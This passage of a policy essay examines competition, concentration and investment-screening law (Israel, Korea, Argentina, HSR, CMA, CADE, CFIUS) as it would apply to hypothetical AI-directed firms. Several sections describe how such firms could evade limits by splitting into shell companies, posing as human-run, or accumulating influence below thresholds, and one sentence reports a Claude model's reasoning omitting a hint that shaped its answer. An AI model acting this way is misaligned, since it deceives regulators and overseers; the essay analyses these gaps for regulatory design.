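Israel passed the closest existing law to a general limit on aggregate concentration in December 2013. Three years earlier, 24 business groups had controlled companies worth about 68% of the stock market, as Botosh (2020), in *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*, reports. The law has three main parts:

- Pyramids. Since December 2019, a group may have no more than two layers of companies with publicly traded shares or bonds.
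- Finance and industry. One owner may not control both a "significant" financial company, with more than 40 billion shekels of assets (about $11 billion in 2013), and a "significant" non-financial company, with annual sales or debts above 6 billion shekels. Inflation adjustments raise both figures over time.
- State licences. Before an authority gives a "concentrated" group rights to essential infrastructure, such as water or electricity, it has to consider the effect on the whole economy and consult a committee of three senior officials.

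The committee's list of concentrated groups had 75 members in 2019 and 91 in July 2026. Strauss, a food company, joined the list because its sales had reached about 7 billion shekels. The Jerusalem Post's *A turnover of NIS 7B has entered Strauss into the list* stresses that nobody suspected the company of wrongdoing. The Israeli law therefore takes account of internal growth, unlike the American bank ceilings. It does not cap Strauss's food sales, but the company now faces a review when it seeks an infrastructure licence or bids for a state company, and it may not control a large bank or insurer.

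The committee can also object to a purchase because of what else the buyer owns. In July 2026 it advised against letting Shapir, an engineering company, buy the Ashdod oil refinery, which controls about 40% of Israel's supply of fuel and cooking gas (ארץ 2026, *ועדת הריכוזיות המליצה*). One of the three members dissented. The head of the Energy Ministry then argued that Ashdod would soon be the country's only refinery and needed a controlling owner to invest about 2 billion shekels (ארץ 2026, *משרד האנרגיה נגד ועדת הריכוזיות*). The Yeshiva World's *REFINERY CONTROL FIGHT* reports that the Competition Authority is considering whether Shapir could buy the refinery if it gave up some of its other businesses. American officials have no comparable power to make a buyer give up other businesses before it enters an unrelated industry.

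The number of Israeli business groups fell from 34 in 2008 to 13 in 2019. Their share of the stock market's value fell from over 70% in 2010 to about 30%. Hamdani and colleagues warn against crediting the 2013 law with the whole decline. It began before the law passed, and several indebted groups lost companies to their creditors as regulators made it harder for them to borrow.

Some families also complied with the law while keeping control of the same businesses. Of the 37 listed companies the law directly affected, 21 left the stock exchange or merged with another company in their group. This worked because the layer limit covers only public companies, as XBMA, a forum on cross-border mergers, points out. An AI-directed firm that owned 500 companies outright and never sold shares or bonds to the public would therefore not have to remove any layers.

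### South Korea's rules for large groups

South Korea has regulated its family-controlled conglomerates, the *chaebol*, for much longer. Each year the Korea Fair Trade Commission designates groups above a certain size. Groups with at least 5 trillion won in assets (about $3.5 billion) have had to meet disclosure requirements, and since 2024 stricter rules have applied to groups whose assets equal at least 0.5% of GDP.

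The commission identifies whoever controls the group in practice and adds up everything that person, their relatives and their companies control. A company belongs to the group if together they are its largest shareholder with at least 30%, or if they have a dominant influence over its management. The second test would suit AI-directed firms better than the American merger rules do, because an operator that makes a company's decisions might count even if it owned no shares. The head of a group does not have to be human. When the online retailer Coupang first qualified in 2021, the commission named the company itself as the head instead of its founder, Bom Kim, a US citizen.

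Designated groups must report their affiliates, shareholders and large internal deals. In the groups under the stricter rules, two affiliates may not own shares in each other, because the same money could then pass back and forth between them, inflating the capital of both and giving the controlling family votes it had not paid for. Since 2014 the rules have also banned new circular chains, in which A owns part of B, B owns part of C and C owns part of A. A large Korean group therefore could not copy the American proposal for two companies that own each other and have no human owner.

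The rules on disclosure and ownership structure do not cap a group's size, and they did not prevent accumulation. Between 2001 and 2017, Samsung's assets grew by 570% and Hyundai Motor's by more than 600%, while the Korean economy grew by about 170% before adjusting for inflation. Hamdani and colleagues add that in 2018 the ten largest groups had 3.7 times the assets of the next twenty, up from 2.2 times in 2008. Much of the growth came from selling phones, chips and cars that people wanted, and a government would be reluctant to punish that.

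### Farmland and broadcasting

Argentina's rural land law of 2011 limits foreign owners to 15% of rural land in the country as a whole and in each province and district. People of one nationality may hold at most 30% of the national quota, or 4.5% of the country's rural land, and one foreign holder may own no more than 1,000 hectares in the most fertile areas. The government records holdings in a national register of rural land. Foreigners own only about 5–6% of rural land nationally, so the national limit has had little direct effect, but some districts exceed 15%.

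President Milei repealed the law by decree in December 2023. In August 2026 his government tried to replace the old ceiling with one of 25% (Cruz, 2026, *Argentina's Senate Strips the Foreign Land Chapter*), but dropped the plan because it lacked the votes (MercoPress, 2026, *Argentine government pulls chapter on land sales to foreigners from Senate debate*). The lower house then put the 2011 limits into the government's own property bill, which the Senate approved by 42 votes to 26 on 19 November (Santamaría Llimona, 2026, *Argentina recupera el límite a la compra de tierras por extranjeros*). *El Senado aprobó la ley que mantiene límites a extranjeros* (iProfesional, 2026) describes the limits as kept rather than restored, possibly because court cases had left the repeal in dispute.

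The law would not limit an AI-directed firm with Argentine owners. If Congress recognised automated companies without shareholders, officials would have to decide whether a company with no owners counts as foreign.

From 1982, Nebraska's constitution barred most corporations from buying farms, but it exempted a family corporation if at least one family member lived on the farm or took part in its daily labour and management. A family that lived elsewhere and left all the work and management to an AI would not have qualified for the exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because it discriminated against owners from other states.

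US broadcasting law has also dealt with owners who do not run their own businesses. In 2004 Congress barred any one owner's stations from reaching more than 39% of television households. Mission Broadcasting owned the New York station WPIX, but a much larger company, Nexstar, ran it under contract. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded that Nexstar had taken control of WPIX without permission and proposed fines of about $1.8 million for the two companies. Officials considered who decided the station's programming, staffing and finances. They could ask the same questions about a company whose owner has handed those decisions to an AI operator.

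### How owners get around the limits

One way to avoid these limits is to hold assets in somebody else's name. In 2021 the Korean commission accused Chung Mong-jin, chairman of the building-materials group KCC, of leaving ten affiliates out of its filings. It said Chung secretly owned one of them through nominees, people who hold shares on someone else's behalf. The omissions had kept KCC's reported assets just below 10 trillion won, then the threshold for stricter rules. A court fined Chung 70 million won, less than $60,000, in 2022. The Korean authorities took years to uncover the omissions, despite decades of experience and mandatory annual disclosure.

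Owners can also split a business so that every part stays below the limit. A human-run group that does this has to pay separate managers for each part. An AI-directed firm could start another company with the same software and a different owner on paper whenever the first one came close to a limit. Regulation XX forbids financial companies from organising themselves to evade its ceiling, but a regulator can use such a clause only after discovering that the parts belong to the same group.

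An owner can grow without breaking a law that covers only purchases, and can wait for politicians to repeal one that restricts growth. From 1987, Korea limited how much companies in the largest business groups could invest in other companies, as a share of their own net assets. The government abolished the limit in 1998, restored it in 2001 and abolished it again in 2009. Hamdani and colleagues think lobbying by the groups may explain such reversals. They contrast Korea with the United States, where the same party kept up the pressure on corporate pyramids for more than a decade. Their comparison covers only four countries, and they call their conclusions tentative. An AI-directed firm without human owners would be well placed to wait for a repeal, since it has no founder who will die and no heirs who want to sell.

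### A ceiling on AI-directed assets

Arbel and colleagues suggest tying an A-corp's permitted size to its conduct, which comes close to a ceiling on AI-directed assets. Legislators would still have to decide what to count, whose holdings to add together and what should happen when a firm reaches the limit.

A limit on firm size would best apply to total assets at current market value, including property on long leases. A limit on liabilities would miss firms without debt, and one on sales would miss firms that hold land but sell little. Values in company accounts can mislead, since a warehouse may be listed at the price paid twenty years ago.

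If the United States capped each firm's assets at Korea's threshold of 0.5% of annual output, the cap would be about $150 billion today. If the economy grew by 5% a year, a firm that started with $1 billion and earned 30% a year would reach the cap after about 23 years. But a hundred firms could each stay just below the cap and together hold almost $15 trillion, even if they all took instructions from one operator.

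Argentina's land law suggests a way to deal with this. It limits how much land foreigners can own as a whole, by nationality, and individually. A government could likewise limit the share of the country's assets under AI direction, the share under any one operator, and the holdings of each firm. The first limit would also cover firms with different operators that run on the same model and behave alike.

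The government could hold a firm at its ceiling without breaking it up, by forbidding further purchases and requiring it to pay out enough profit that it grows no faster than the economy. Human owners would receive the money as dividends. If a firm had no owners, the state would have to collect the money as a tax.

Critics could fairly call any such threshold arbitrary. Nobody can show that a firm becomes dangerous when its share of annual output rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, and existing ceilings are partly the result of bargaining. Congress settled on 39% for television in 2004 because two large broadcasters, Viacom and News Corporation, already reached nearly that share and would have had to sell stations under a lower ceiling. Israel and Korea attach duties to their thresholds instead of an outright ban, so setting one a few per cent too high or too low does less harm.

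A ceiling could also waste good management. A bakery chain that had reached its limit would have no reason to open a shop in a town that wanted one, and the dispute over the Ashdod refinery shows that a country can need investment from a buyer it considers too large. The loss of efficiency would depend on how well the firms perform. Hamdani and colleagues report that companies in Israeli groups did no better than independent ones and spent relatively little on research, so breaking up those groups probably reduced efficiency very little. If AI systems turned out to be much better managers than people, the loss would be far greater.

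The most serious difficulty is identifying which firms an AI directs. A ceiling would give those firms another reason to pose as human-run. A legislature could reverse the burden of proof by applying the ceiling to every firm above a certain size unless the firm showed that people made its main decisions. The test could borrow the FCC's questions about staffing and finances, or Nebraska's about daily management. Walmart could pass such a test today. If AI replaced its managers as soon as Petersson expects, Walmart would fail, and the government would have to decide whether to enforce the ceiling against one of the largest employers in the world.

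## Minority stakes and influence through contracts

A firm can gain power over a company without buying it. It can hold 9% of the shares, lend the company money, supply something the company cannot do without, or license its technology and hire its engineers. A ceiling on what a firm controls would not cover these arrangements unless the law also counted influence, and competition laws differ widely on whether influence counts. Since 2023, a series of deals between large technology companies and AI developers has tested several of these laws.

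### What US investors must report

The HSR Act exempts an investor from filing if it will hold no more than 10% of a company's voting shares and buys them "solely for the purpose of investment". The exemption has no dollar limit, so a firm could buy 10% of each of 50 companies worth $50 billion apiece and hold $250 billion of shares without filing under the Act. To qualify, the firm must have no intention of taking part in the companies' basic business decisions. It may vote its shares, but the FTC warned when it wrote the rule in 1978 that conduct such as nominating a director, asking other shareholders for their votes or competing with the company could be inconsistent with a passive purpose.

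Other rules leave room for holdings that bring more influence:

- Securities without votes. An investor does not have to report buying non-voting shares. It can also make a loan that converts into voting shares and report nothing until it converts the loan.
- Partnerships and LLCs. An interest in one of these is reportable only if it gives control under the HSR Act's test of profits and assets. An investor could take 49% of an LLC's profits along with the right to appoint its manager, and still have nothing to report.
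- Further purchases. After reporting a stake, an investor can usually keep buying for five years until it reaches the next threshold. If it reported a $1.5 billion stake in a company worth $20 billion, it could go from 7.5% to just under 25% without another filing.

The agencies can still sue over a stake that nobody reported. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont, a chemical company, over a 23% stake in General Motors bought about forty years earlier. The stake had helped du Pont win General Motors' orders for paint and fabrics. But the government had to show harm in those markets, as it would for a full merger.

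### Proving what an investor intended

The passive-investment exemption depends on the buyer's intent, which the agencies have to prove. In 2011 funds managed by Third Point, a hedge fund firm, bought shares in the internet company Yahoo and relied on the exemption. The FTC alleged that Third Point was meanwhile asking people whether they would join Yahoo's board or become its chief executive, and was discussing a campaign to replace the directors. Third Point settled in 2015 without a fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the purchases posed little risk to competition and the case would discourage useful pressure from shareholders.

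ValueAct, another activist investor, bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes after the two oilfield companies agreed to merge in 2014. The Justice Department argued that ValueAct had planned from the start to help the merger through and to press for other changes if the merger failed, citing the investor's internal documents and its meetings with executives. ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016 to settle.

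In both cases, the evidence of intent was what people had told others they wanted. An AI investor's records could provide similar evidence, but the FTC's rule concerns the intention of the person who acquires the shares, and software is not a person. A passive owner of the investing firm could truthfully say that they had no plans for the company whose shares it bought. A court would probably attribute the AI's purpose to the firm, as it would an employee's, but no court has yet had to decide this.

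Intent would be harder to establish if the AI had no plan when it bought the shares. An AI told to maximise returns might buy 8% of a packaging company because the shares look cheap, and a month later send the managers a proposal to close two factories. The exemption depends on what the investor intended at the time of purchase. An investor whose purpose changes later has to file before buying more shares, but not for those it already holds. The AI's own explanation may not show what it intended either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model's written reasoning often omitted a hint that had changed its answer.

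Conditions on conduct would work better than a test of intent. The rules could require a firm that wants the exemption for AI-directed purchases to block its AI from contacting the companies' managers, proposing directors or voting on anything except routine matters. Owners can build these limits into the software's permissions, and officials can check them without having to determine the AI's intent. The FTC took a step in this direction in 2020, when it proposed exempting most stakes of up to 10% regardless of the buyer's intent, unless the buyer competed with the company or had certain other ties to it. It never adopted the proposal.

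### One manager for two rivals

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and minor overlaps. The government does not have to prove that the arrangement raised prices. Congress worried that someone who knew both companies' plans and owed loyalty to both would keep them from competing hard.

An AI that manages two rival bakery chains raises the same worry, but it cannot legally be a director or officer of either. The agencies have long argued that a company breaks the rule if it places different employees on the boards of two competitors. They could try to extend this argument to a company whose AI agents do the work of chief executive at both chains, but an outside contractor holds no office, however many decisions it makes. Congress could close this gap by extending the ban to anyone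 who manages two competitors under contract, a much smaller change than rewriting merger law.

### European tests of influence

The EU's merger rules cover any lasting change of control over a company. Control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" through shares, contracts or other means. A shareholder with a 35% stake can have control if so few other shareholders vote that it usually wins. An investor can also have control through a veto over the budget or the appointment of senior managers.

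UK law goes further. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. Below it is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice, and the lowest is material influence over that policy. A stake above 25% normally gives material influence because its holder can block certain shareholder resolutions, and the CMA sometimes examines stakes of 15% or less.

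In Germany, buying 25% of a company's shares counts as a merger whether or not it brings any influence. A smaller stake also counts if it gives the buyer "competitively significant influence", for example through a seat on the board. Companies that meet the turnover thresholds must report such stakes before completing the purchase.

The choice of test decided whether regulators could make the airline Ryanair sell shares in its Irish rival Aer Lingus. From 2006 Ryanair built up a stake of almost 30% while trying to buy the whole company. The European Commission blocked the takeover in 2007 but could not make Ryanair sell the shares, because they did not give it control. In 2013 the UK's Competition Commission, a forerunner of the CMA, found that the same shares gave Ryanair material influence and could deter other airlines from combining with Aer Lingus. It ordered Ryanair to cut its stake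 to 5%.

The European tests suit AI-directed firms better than the HSR Act does because they can cover power gained by contract. If Andon Labs signed a long contract for its agent Pion to run a British company, Andon Labs might acquire material influence over the company, or even control, without owning any shares. But if that company were a bakery with £3 million of sales, it would probably meet neither the turnover nor the market-share test for a CMA review.

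### Microsoft and OpenAI

Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI developers and large technology companies, and found that merger law did not cover most of them (Vaithyanathan 2026, *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*). Humans ran all the buyers, but these cases are the best available evidence of how authorities judge influence built up in stages.

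Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by the time of the CMA's decision. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it. The decision weighs three sources of power:

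1. Investment. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board, and its vetoes were mostly of the kind investors use to protect their money. Its internal documents nonetheless showed that it had used its position as main funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.
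2. Computing. OpenAI could not train or sell its models without vast computing capacity, and for years Microsoft was its only supplier. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal over most new capacity instead, so OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft did not supply it.
3. Technology. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI dropped a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but it did reach an agreement with Apple.

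The CMA also examined Altman's dismissal, which Microsoft learned of less than an hour before the public announcement. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without this support, but found that his own efforts and those of OpenAI's executives and staff had also mattered, so Microsoft had influenced events but not determined them.

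On this evidence, the CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control. Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, so it had not moved to a higher level of control and there was no merger to review. The CMA could no longer review the original investment because too much time had passed. It had not reviewed that investment in 2019 because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. The CMA expressly left open whether the partnership harms competition.

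This reasoning would help a patient investor. Suppose an AI-directed firm buys 20% of each of 50 young companies, which gives it material influence while they are too small to attract attention. The CMA's four-month deadline would probably pass without an investigation. British law can treat steps taken within two years as a single acquisition, but a firm that spreads its steps over ten years avoids that rule. It can then add loans, supply contracts and licences until the companies depend on it heavily, and the CMA gets another chance to investigate only if the firm's influence becomes control. It is also hard to predict when that happens. The CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and control, and a new supply agreement announced six weeks before the decision weighed heavily in it.

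Evidence would also be harder to gather if AI systems ran both companies. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, then nine months later supplied examples of how Microsoft could apply pressure. Officials got much of their information from executives' messages and from a company that had begun to resent its partner. With AI managers, such messages might still exist, but a manager content with the arrangement would have no reason to volunteer them.

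Germany's Federal Cartel Office had already decided in 2023 that merger control did not apply, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first invested. Vaithyanathan reports that after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The basis of Microsoft's power had shifted again, from a supply contract to a larger formal shareholding.

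### Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had no power to review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, regardless of how much influence Amazon had, because the companies fell below its thresholds for turnover and share of supply. PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI* quotes the CMA's finding that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the two companies together did not supply 25% of any product or service.

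Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also investigated Amazon's relationship with Anthropic, for almost two years. Amazon had invested through two loans convertible into shares (InfoMoney, *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa*, 2026). CADE asked whether the investment, combined with Anthropic's commitments to use Amazon's cloud, gave Amazon more influence than an ordinary minority investor would have (Baumert, *Brazil antitrust regulator probes Amazon-Anthropic ties*, 2026). It closed the case in September 2026, after the commissioner in charge found that the companies did not have to notify the deals (Correio do Povo, *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para desenvolvimento de IA generativa*).

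Documents for Anthropic's stock market listing then showed that Amazon was set to own nearly 15% of the company and Google about 14%, in non-voting shares (Folha de S.Paulo's *Amazon e Google terão cerca de 28% da Anthropic após IPO* (2026)). Amazon had converted only some of its notes into shares, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon e Google vão ter quase 30% da Anthropic após IPO* (2026). The non-voting shares gain votes when their holder sells them.

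Shareholders' votes are a poor guide to their influence over Anthropic. Folha de S.Paulo's *Prospecto do IPO da Anthropic revela dependência de parcerias com gigantes* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 47% of its previous year's sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. A company that sells so much through its shareholders has reason to consider their wishes even if they never vote. Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, because they want Claude to attract customers to their clouds, and having two such partners probably leaves Anthropic freer than having one would. An AI-directed firm could gain similar influence over a company through loans, non-voting shares and a distribution contract, and the HSR Act might never require it to file a report.

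Authorities have had less trouble with Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that the investment gave Microsoft no material influence, after examining whether commitments to buy computing capacity and distribute models had made Mistral dependent on Microsoft. CADE dismissed its case in May 2026 because Microsoft held less than 5% and the evidence showed no harm to competition. These decisions are reassuring because they suggest that authorities applying tests of influence do not treat every investment with a supply contract as a merger.

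### Licence-and-hire deals

Some technology companies have taken over most of what makes a start-up valuable without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed the technology of Inflection, an AI developer, and hired almost all its staff. By August, Google had made a similar deal with Character.AI, and Amazon had made one with Adept. The legal scholar Alexandros Kazimirov calls these deals "quasi-mergers". The licence fee pays off the start-up's investors, its best engineers move to the larger company, and what remains of the start-up pursues a less ambitious business.

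Such a deal is hard to fit into US merger law. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets under the HSR Act, but a non-exclusive one normally does not, and hiring people is not a purchase. To challenge the deal afterwards, the agencies would have to show that it was really an acquisition. Kazimirov suggests treating the engineers as the assets sold, but adds that courts should not stop people changing jobs. He would rather have the agencies review a series of similar deals together, and make a large company reduce its influence over another AI developer for each one it absorbs this way. That approach would suit gradual accumulation, but a court would have to accept that the separate deals belong to one pattern.

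Other authorities looked past the form of the Inflection deal:

- The CMA held in 2024 that the staff and know-how amounted to a business, so the deal was a merger, and cleared it because it did not threaten competition.
- The European Commission also considered it a merger, but it took no decision because the seven member states that had referred the deal withdrew their requests, as ThePrint reports. They did so after the *Illumina* judgment limited such referrals.
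- Germany's authority agreed that it was a merger but found that Inflection had no substantial business in Germany.
- CADE reasoned that a start-up's main assets are often its technology and its people, so the deal followed the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. The companies' Brazilian turnover was too low for compulsory notification, but CADE used its call-in power in May 2026 and gave them 30 days to notify.

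Microsoft notified CADE of the deal in June (Baumert 2026, *Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review*), and CADE later approved it without conditions, according to MLex's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. The call-in power therefore did bring the deal under review, but more than two years after the staff had moved. At the same session, CADE dismissed a case about Google and Character.AI, partly because so much time had passed that a review would have been of little practical use. It stressed that this did not mean it would approve similar deals in future, and opened investigations into Google's deals with two more start-ups, Windsurf and Hume AI. It also dropped its case on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which does no business in Brazil.

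In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, an AI chip designer, on a non-exclusive basis, and hired its founder and other senior staff. The reported price was about $20 billion. The following month, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review, and the US Senate asked Nvidia for information, as Vaithyanathan notes. No FTC lawsuit against a licence-and-hire deal is publicly known. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a generally permissive climate for US technology deals.

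An AI-directed firm might not need to hire a rival's staff to take over its business. Authorities recognised the Inflection deal as a merger partly because a whole team changed employer, which is easy to see and hard to explain as ordinary trade. A firm whose software does its work could instead license a rival's data, programs and customer records and have its own AI learn the business. Officials would then have to decide whether a licence alone can transfer a business. CADE's reasoning about economic substance would allow them to conclude that it can, but the HSR Act's treatment of non-exclusive licences would not.

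### Small stakes in many rivals

An investor can also weaken competition by owning a small stake in every company in a market, which economists call common ownership. An airline that cuts its fares takes passengers from its rivals. If its largest shareholders also own shares in those rivals, their losses on those shares offset part of their gain on the airline, so they have less reason to want the cut.

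Economists measure the effect by adding a term to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. For two companies with market shares s₁ and s₂ and the same pattern of ownership, the addition is

2 × s₁ × s₂ × w,

where w is the weight that each company's managers give to a dollar of their rival's profit compared with a dollar of their own. The usual method calculates w from shareholdings. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route, so the ordinary index is 5,000. One fund owns 10% of both, and each airline also has a separate investor with 20%. If investors' influence is proportional to their shares, then

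w = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2,

and the addition is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.2 = 1,000 points. That is ten times the increase at which US officials begin to presume that a merger in a concentrated market is unlawful.

In a 2018 study, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied this measure to US airline routes from 2001 to 2014. They estimated that common ownership had made tickets 3–7% more expensive on the average route. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 takeover of another large fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with air travel. Fares rose more on routes where the takeover increased common ownership more.

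The economists Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and concluded that the link with fares came from the market shares in the formula, not from ownership, and that the results depended on who was assumed to control airlines during bankruptcy. The formula can also produce odd results. If the two airlines in the example had no 20% investors, only thousands of tiny ones, w would be 1 and the index would reach 10,000, as if a fund with 10% of each airline had merged them. An index fund's small team also deals with thousands of companies and rarely discusses prices, so it is unclear how the fund would get an airline to keep its fares up. The airline evidence is too contested to support a ban on common ownership.

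In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the managers had bought large stakes in competing coal companies and used them to press for lower output in the name of climate policy, which raised coal prices. The managers replied that they were passive investors. In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims in *Texas v. BlackRock* proceed. The ruling means that the alleged conduct, if proved, could be illegal, and that a fund manager cannot end such a case early just by calling itself passive.

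One reason for doubting the theory would not apply to an AI-directed investor, because it could study every route and write to every airline's managers with almost no effort. A 5% stake might therefore give it more influence than the same stake gives an index fund. If it stayed silent, the airlines' managers would still know who their shareholders were, but there would be no public commitments or meetings like those the states rely on in their case against the fund managers.

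### Reviewing control gained by contract

Two American law professors have proposed that Congress extend merger review to contracts that give one company control over another. US courts can already recognise such control for other purposes. In a 1981 Minnesota case, the grain company Cargill had financed a local grain elevator, bought most of its grain and required it to get Cargill's consent for important decisions. The court held that Cargill had taken control of the elevator and had to pay its debts to farmers, although Cargill owned no part of the business.

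The proposal would apply a similar test to competition. Officials would ask whether a contract accounts for most of a company's business, whether losing it would ruin the company, whether the company depends on its partner for money or technology, and whether the contract dictates how the company operates or prevents other partnerships. Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI would have met several of these conditions. Only powerful companies would have to report their contracts, and only valuable ones lasting five years or more.

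The main objection, from Vaithyanathan, is that a standard broad enough to identify dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. A bakery franchise, for example, depends entirely on its contract with the franchisor, which sets its recipes and opening hours and forbids it to sell other brands, yet few people would regard signing that contract as a merger. Venture capital funds and banks also ask for vetoes over a company's new debts or its sale. If each of these arrangements needed a government review, a young company could run out of money while it waited.

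The proposal's supporters point out that the EU and Britain already use tests based on control and see few cases about contracts. This is only partly reassuring, because notification is voluntary in Britain and its experience is therefore weak evidence of what a compulsory system would cost. The limits on size, power and duration are a better answer to the objection, since they would exempt nearly all franchises and start-up investments. The CMA's distinction between vetoes that protect an investor's money and powers to shape commercial policy would remove many of the remaining doubtful cases.

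But the same limits would exempt an AI-directed firm that accumulates gradually. A firm with 5% of each of 200 markets would lack the market power that triggers a report, and it could sign one-year contracts and renew them every year, since negotiating costs it almost nothing. To address accumulation, a rule would have to count contracts together. It could require a company to list the businesses it has the right to run, or whose budgets it can veto, once their combined assets passed some large figure, such as $1 billion. A franchisor that sets recipes but not budgets would have nothing to list, nor would a bank that can only stop borrowers from taking on new debt. An operator running a thousand small companies would appear in official records for the first time, although the authority would still need a legal ground to object to any of its contracts.

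## When investment screening applies

Investment screening does not require harm to competition, so it could stop a purchase that merger law permits, such as that of a small stake or a company in an unrelated industry. But officials' power depends on who the buyer is, what the target does and how much influence the buyer gains.

### What makes a buyer foreign

CFIUS can ordinarily act only if the buyer is a "foreign person". The definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers foreign nationals, governments and entities, and any company that one of them controls or could control. A Delaware company is therefore a foreign person if a Canadian controls it.

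According to CustomsMobile's *§ 800.220*, an organisation formed under foreign law is a foreign entity if its principal place of business is outside the United States or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges. It is exempt if it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. An American can therefore buy US businesses through a wholly owned Cayman company without coming under CFIUS jurisdiction.

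Control has a much wider meaning here than in the HSR Act. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines it as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether or not exercised". The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, an informal agreement to act together or "other means". Important matters include selling the main assets, closing facilities, approving the budget and dismissing senior managers. There is no minimum shareholding, as the examples in the rule show:

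- A foreign fund with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts.
- An investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives.
- An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.
- An investor with 20% does not have control if it has irrevocably agreed to stay passive.

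In another example, two investors each hold 49% of a partnership, and a general partner with 2% makes all the important decisions. CFIUS treats only the general partner as having control. Its test is therefore much better suited than the HSR Act's to a firm whose owners let someone else make its decisions.

### Small stakes, new facilities and contracts

In 2018 Congress let CFIUS review some investments that do not give the investor control. The target has to work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of the three things listed in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*: access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. For example, CFIUS can review a 4% stake in a maker of critical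 technology if it comes with a board observer's place.

Outside these sectors, a stake of up to 10% is exempt, whatever its price, if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment. CFIUS's definition of passive investment excludes investors who later develop another purpose, so it is better suited than the HSR Act to an AI whose plans change after the purchase.

eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets foreigners invest in sensitive companies through an American-managed fund without a review, as long as they have no power over its investments and no access to technical information. An AI-directed American fund could use this rule to buy stakes with foreign money.

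Several other ways of growing fall partly or wholly outside CFIUS's power, according to the rules and examples in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.301*:

- New facilities. A foreign firm that builds its own factory has not acquired a US business.
- Bare assets. Buying an empty warehouse does not count, but buying one together with its staff, customer list, equipment and software does.
- Contracts. A foreign firm may agree to buy a factory's whole output of armoured personnel carriers, or license the technology to make them, without a review.
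- Loans. A loan does not count by itself, but it may if it brings rights typical of a shareholder, such as choosing directors.
- Later purchases. If CFIUS clears a 40% stake that brings control, the same buyer can generally acquire the other 60% without another review.

The last exemption makes the first review especially important, because an AI-directed firm could obtain clearance while its stake and plans were modest and then complete the takeover years later.

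Separate rules on real estate cover some new facilities. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* describes President Biden's 2024 order that an ultimately Chinese-owned company give up land it had planned to use for mining cryptocurrency near an Air Force base. The order depended on the location, and the same facility a few hundred miles away might have needed no approval from CFIUS.

### Four AI-directed buyers

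Suppose four AI-directed firms each want to buy an American company that makes control equipment for power stations.

The first is a Delaware company owned by two Americans, and it uses an American developer's AI. No foreign person controls it, so CFIUS has no power over the purchase. The firm could buy every other maker of such equipment, and then a thousand companies in other industries, and still not be a foreign person. CFIUS could not intervene even if the two owners had no idea what the AI was buying.

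The second firm has foreign owners. If one Norwegian owns all of it, the firm is a foreign person even if the owner never makes a decision, because the power to control it counts whether or not the owner uses it. The answer is less clear for a Delaware company with twenty unrelated foreign shareholders who hold 5% each. The company is not a foreign entity, and none of the shareholders controls it alone. In CFIUS's example, five foreign investors with 10% each have control if they vote as a block, but not if they have no arrangement to act together. The twenty shareholders might have such an arrangement if they all agreed to let the same AI run the company, but the rules do not address this.

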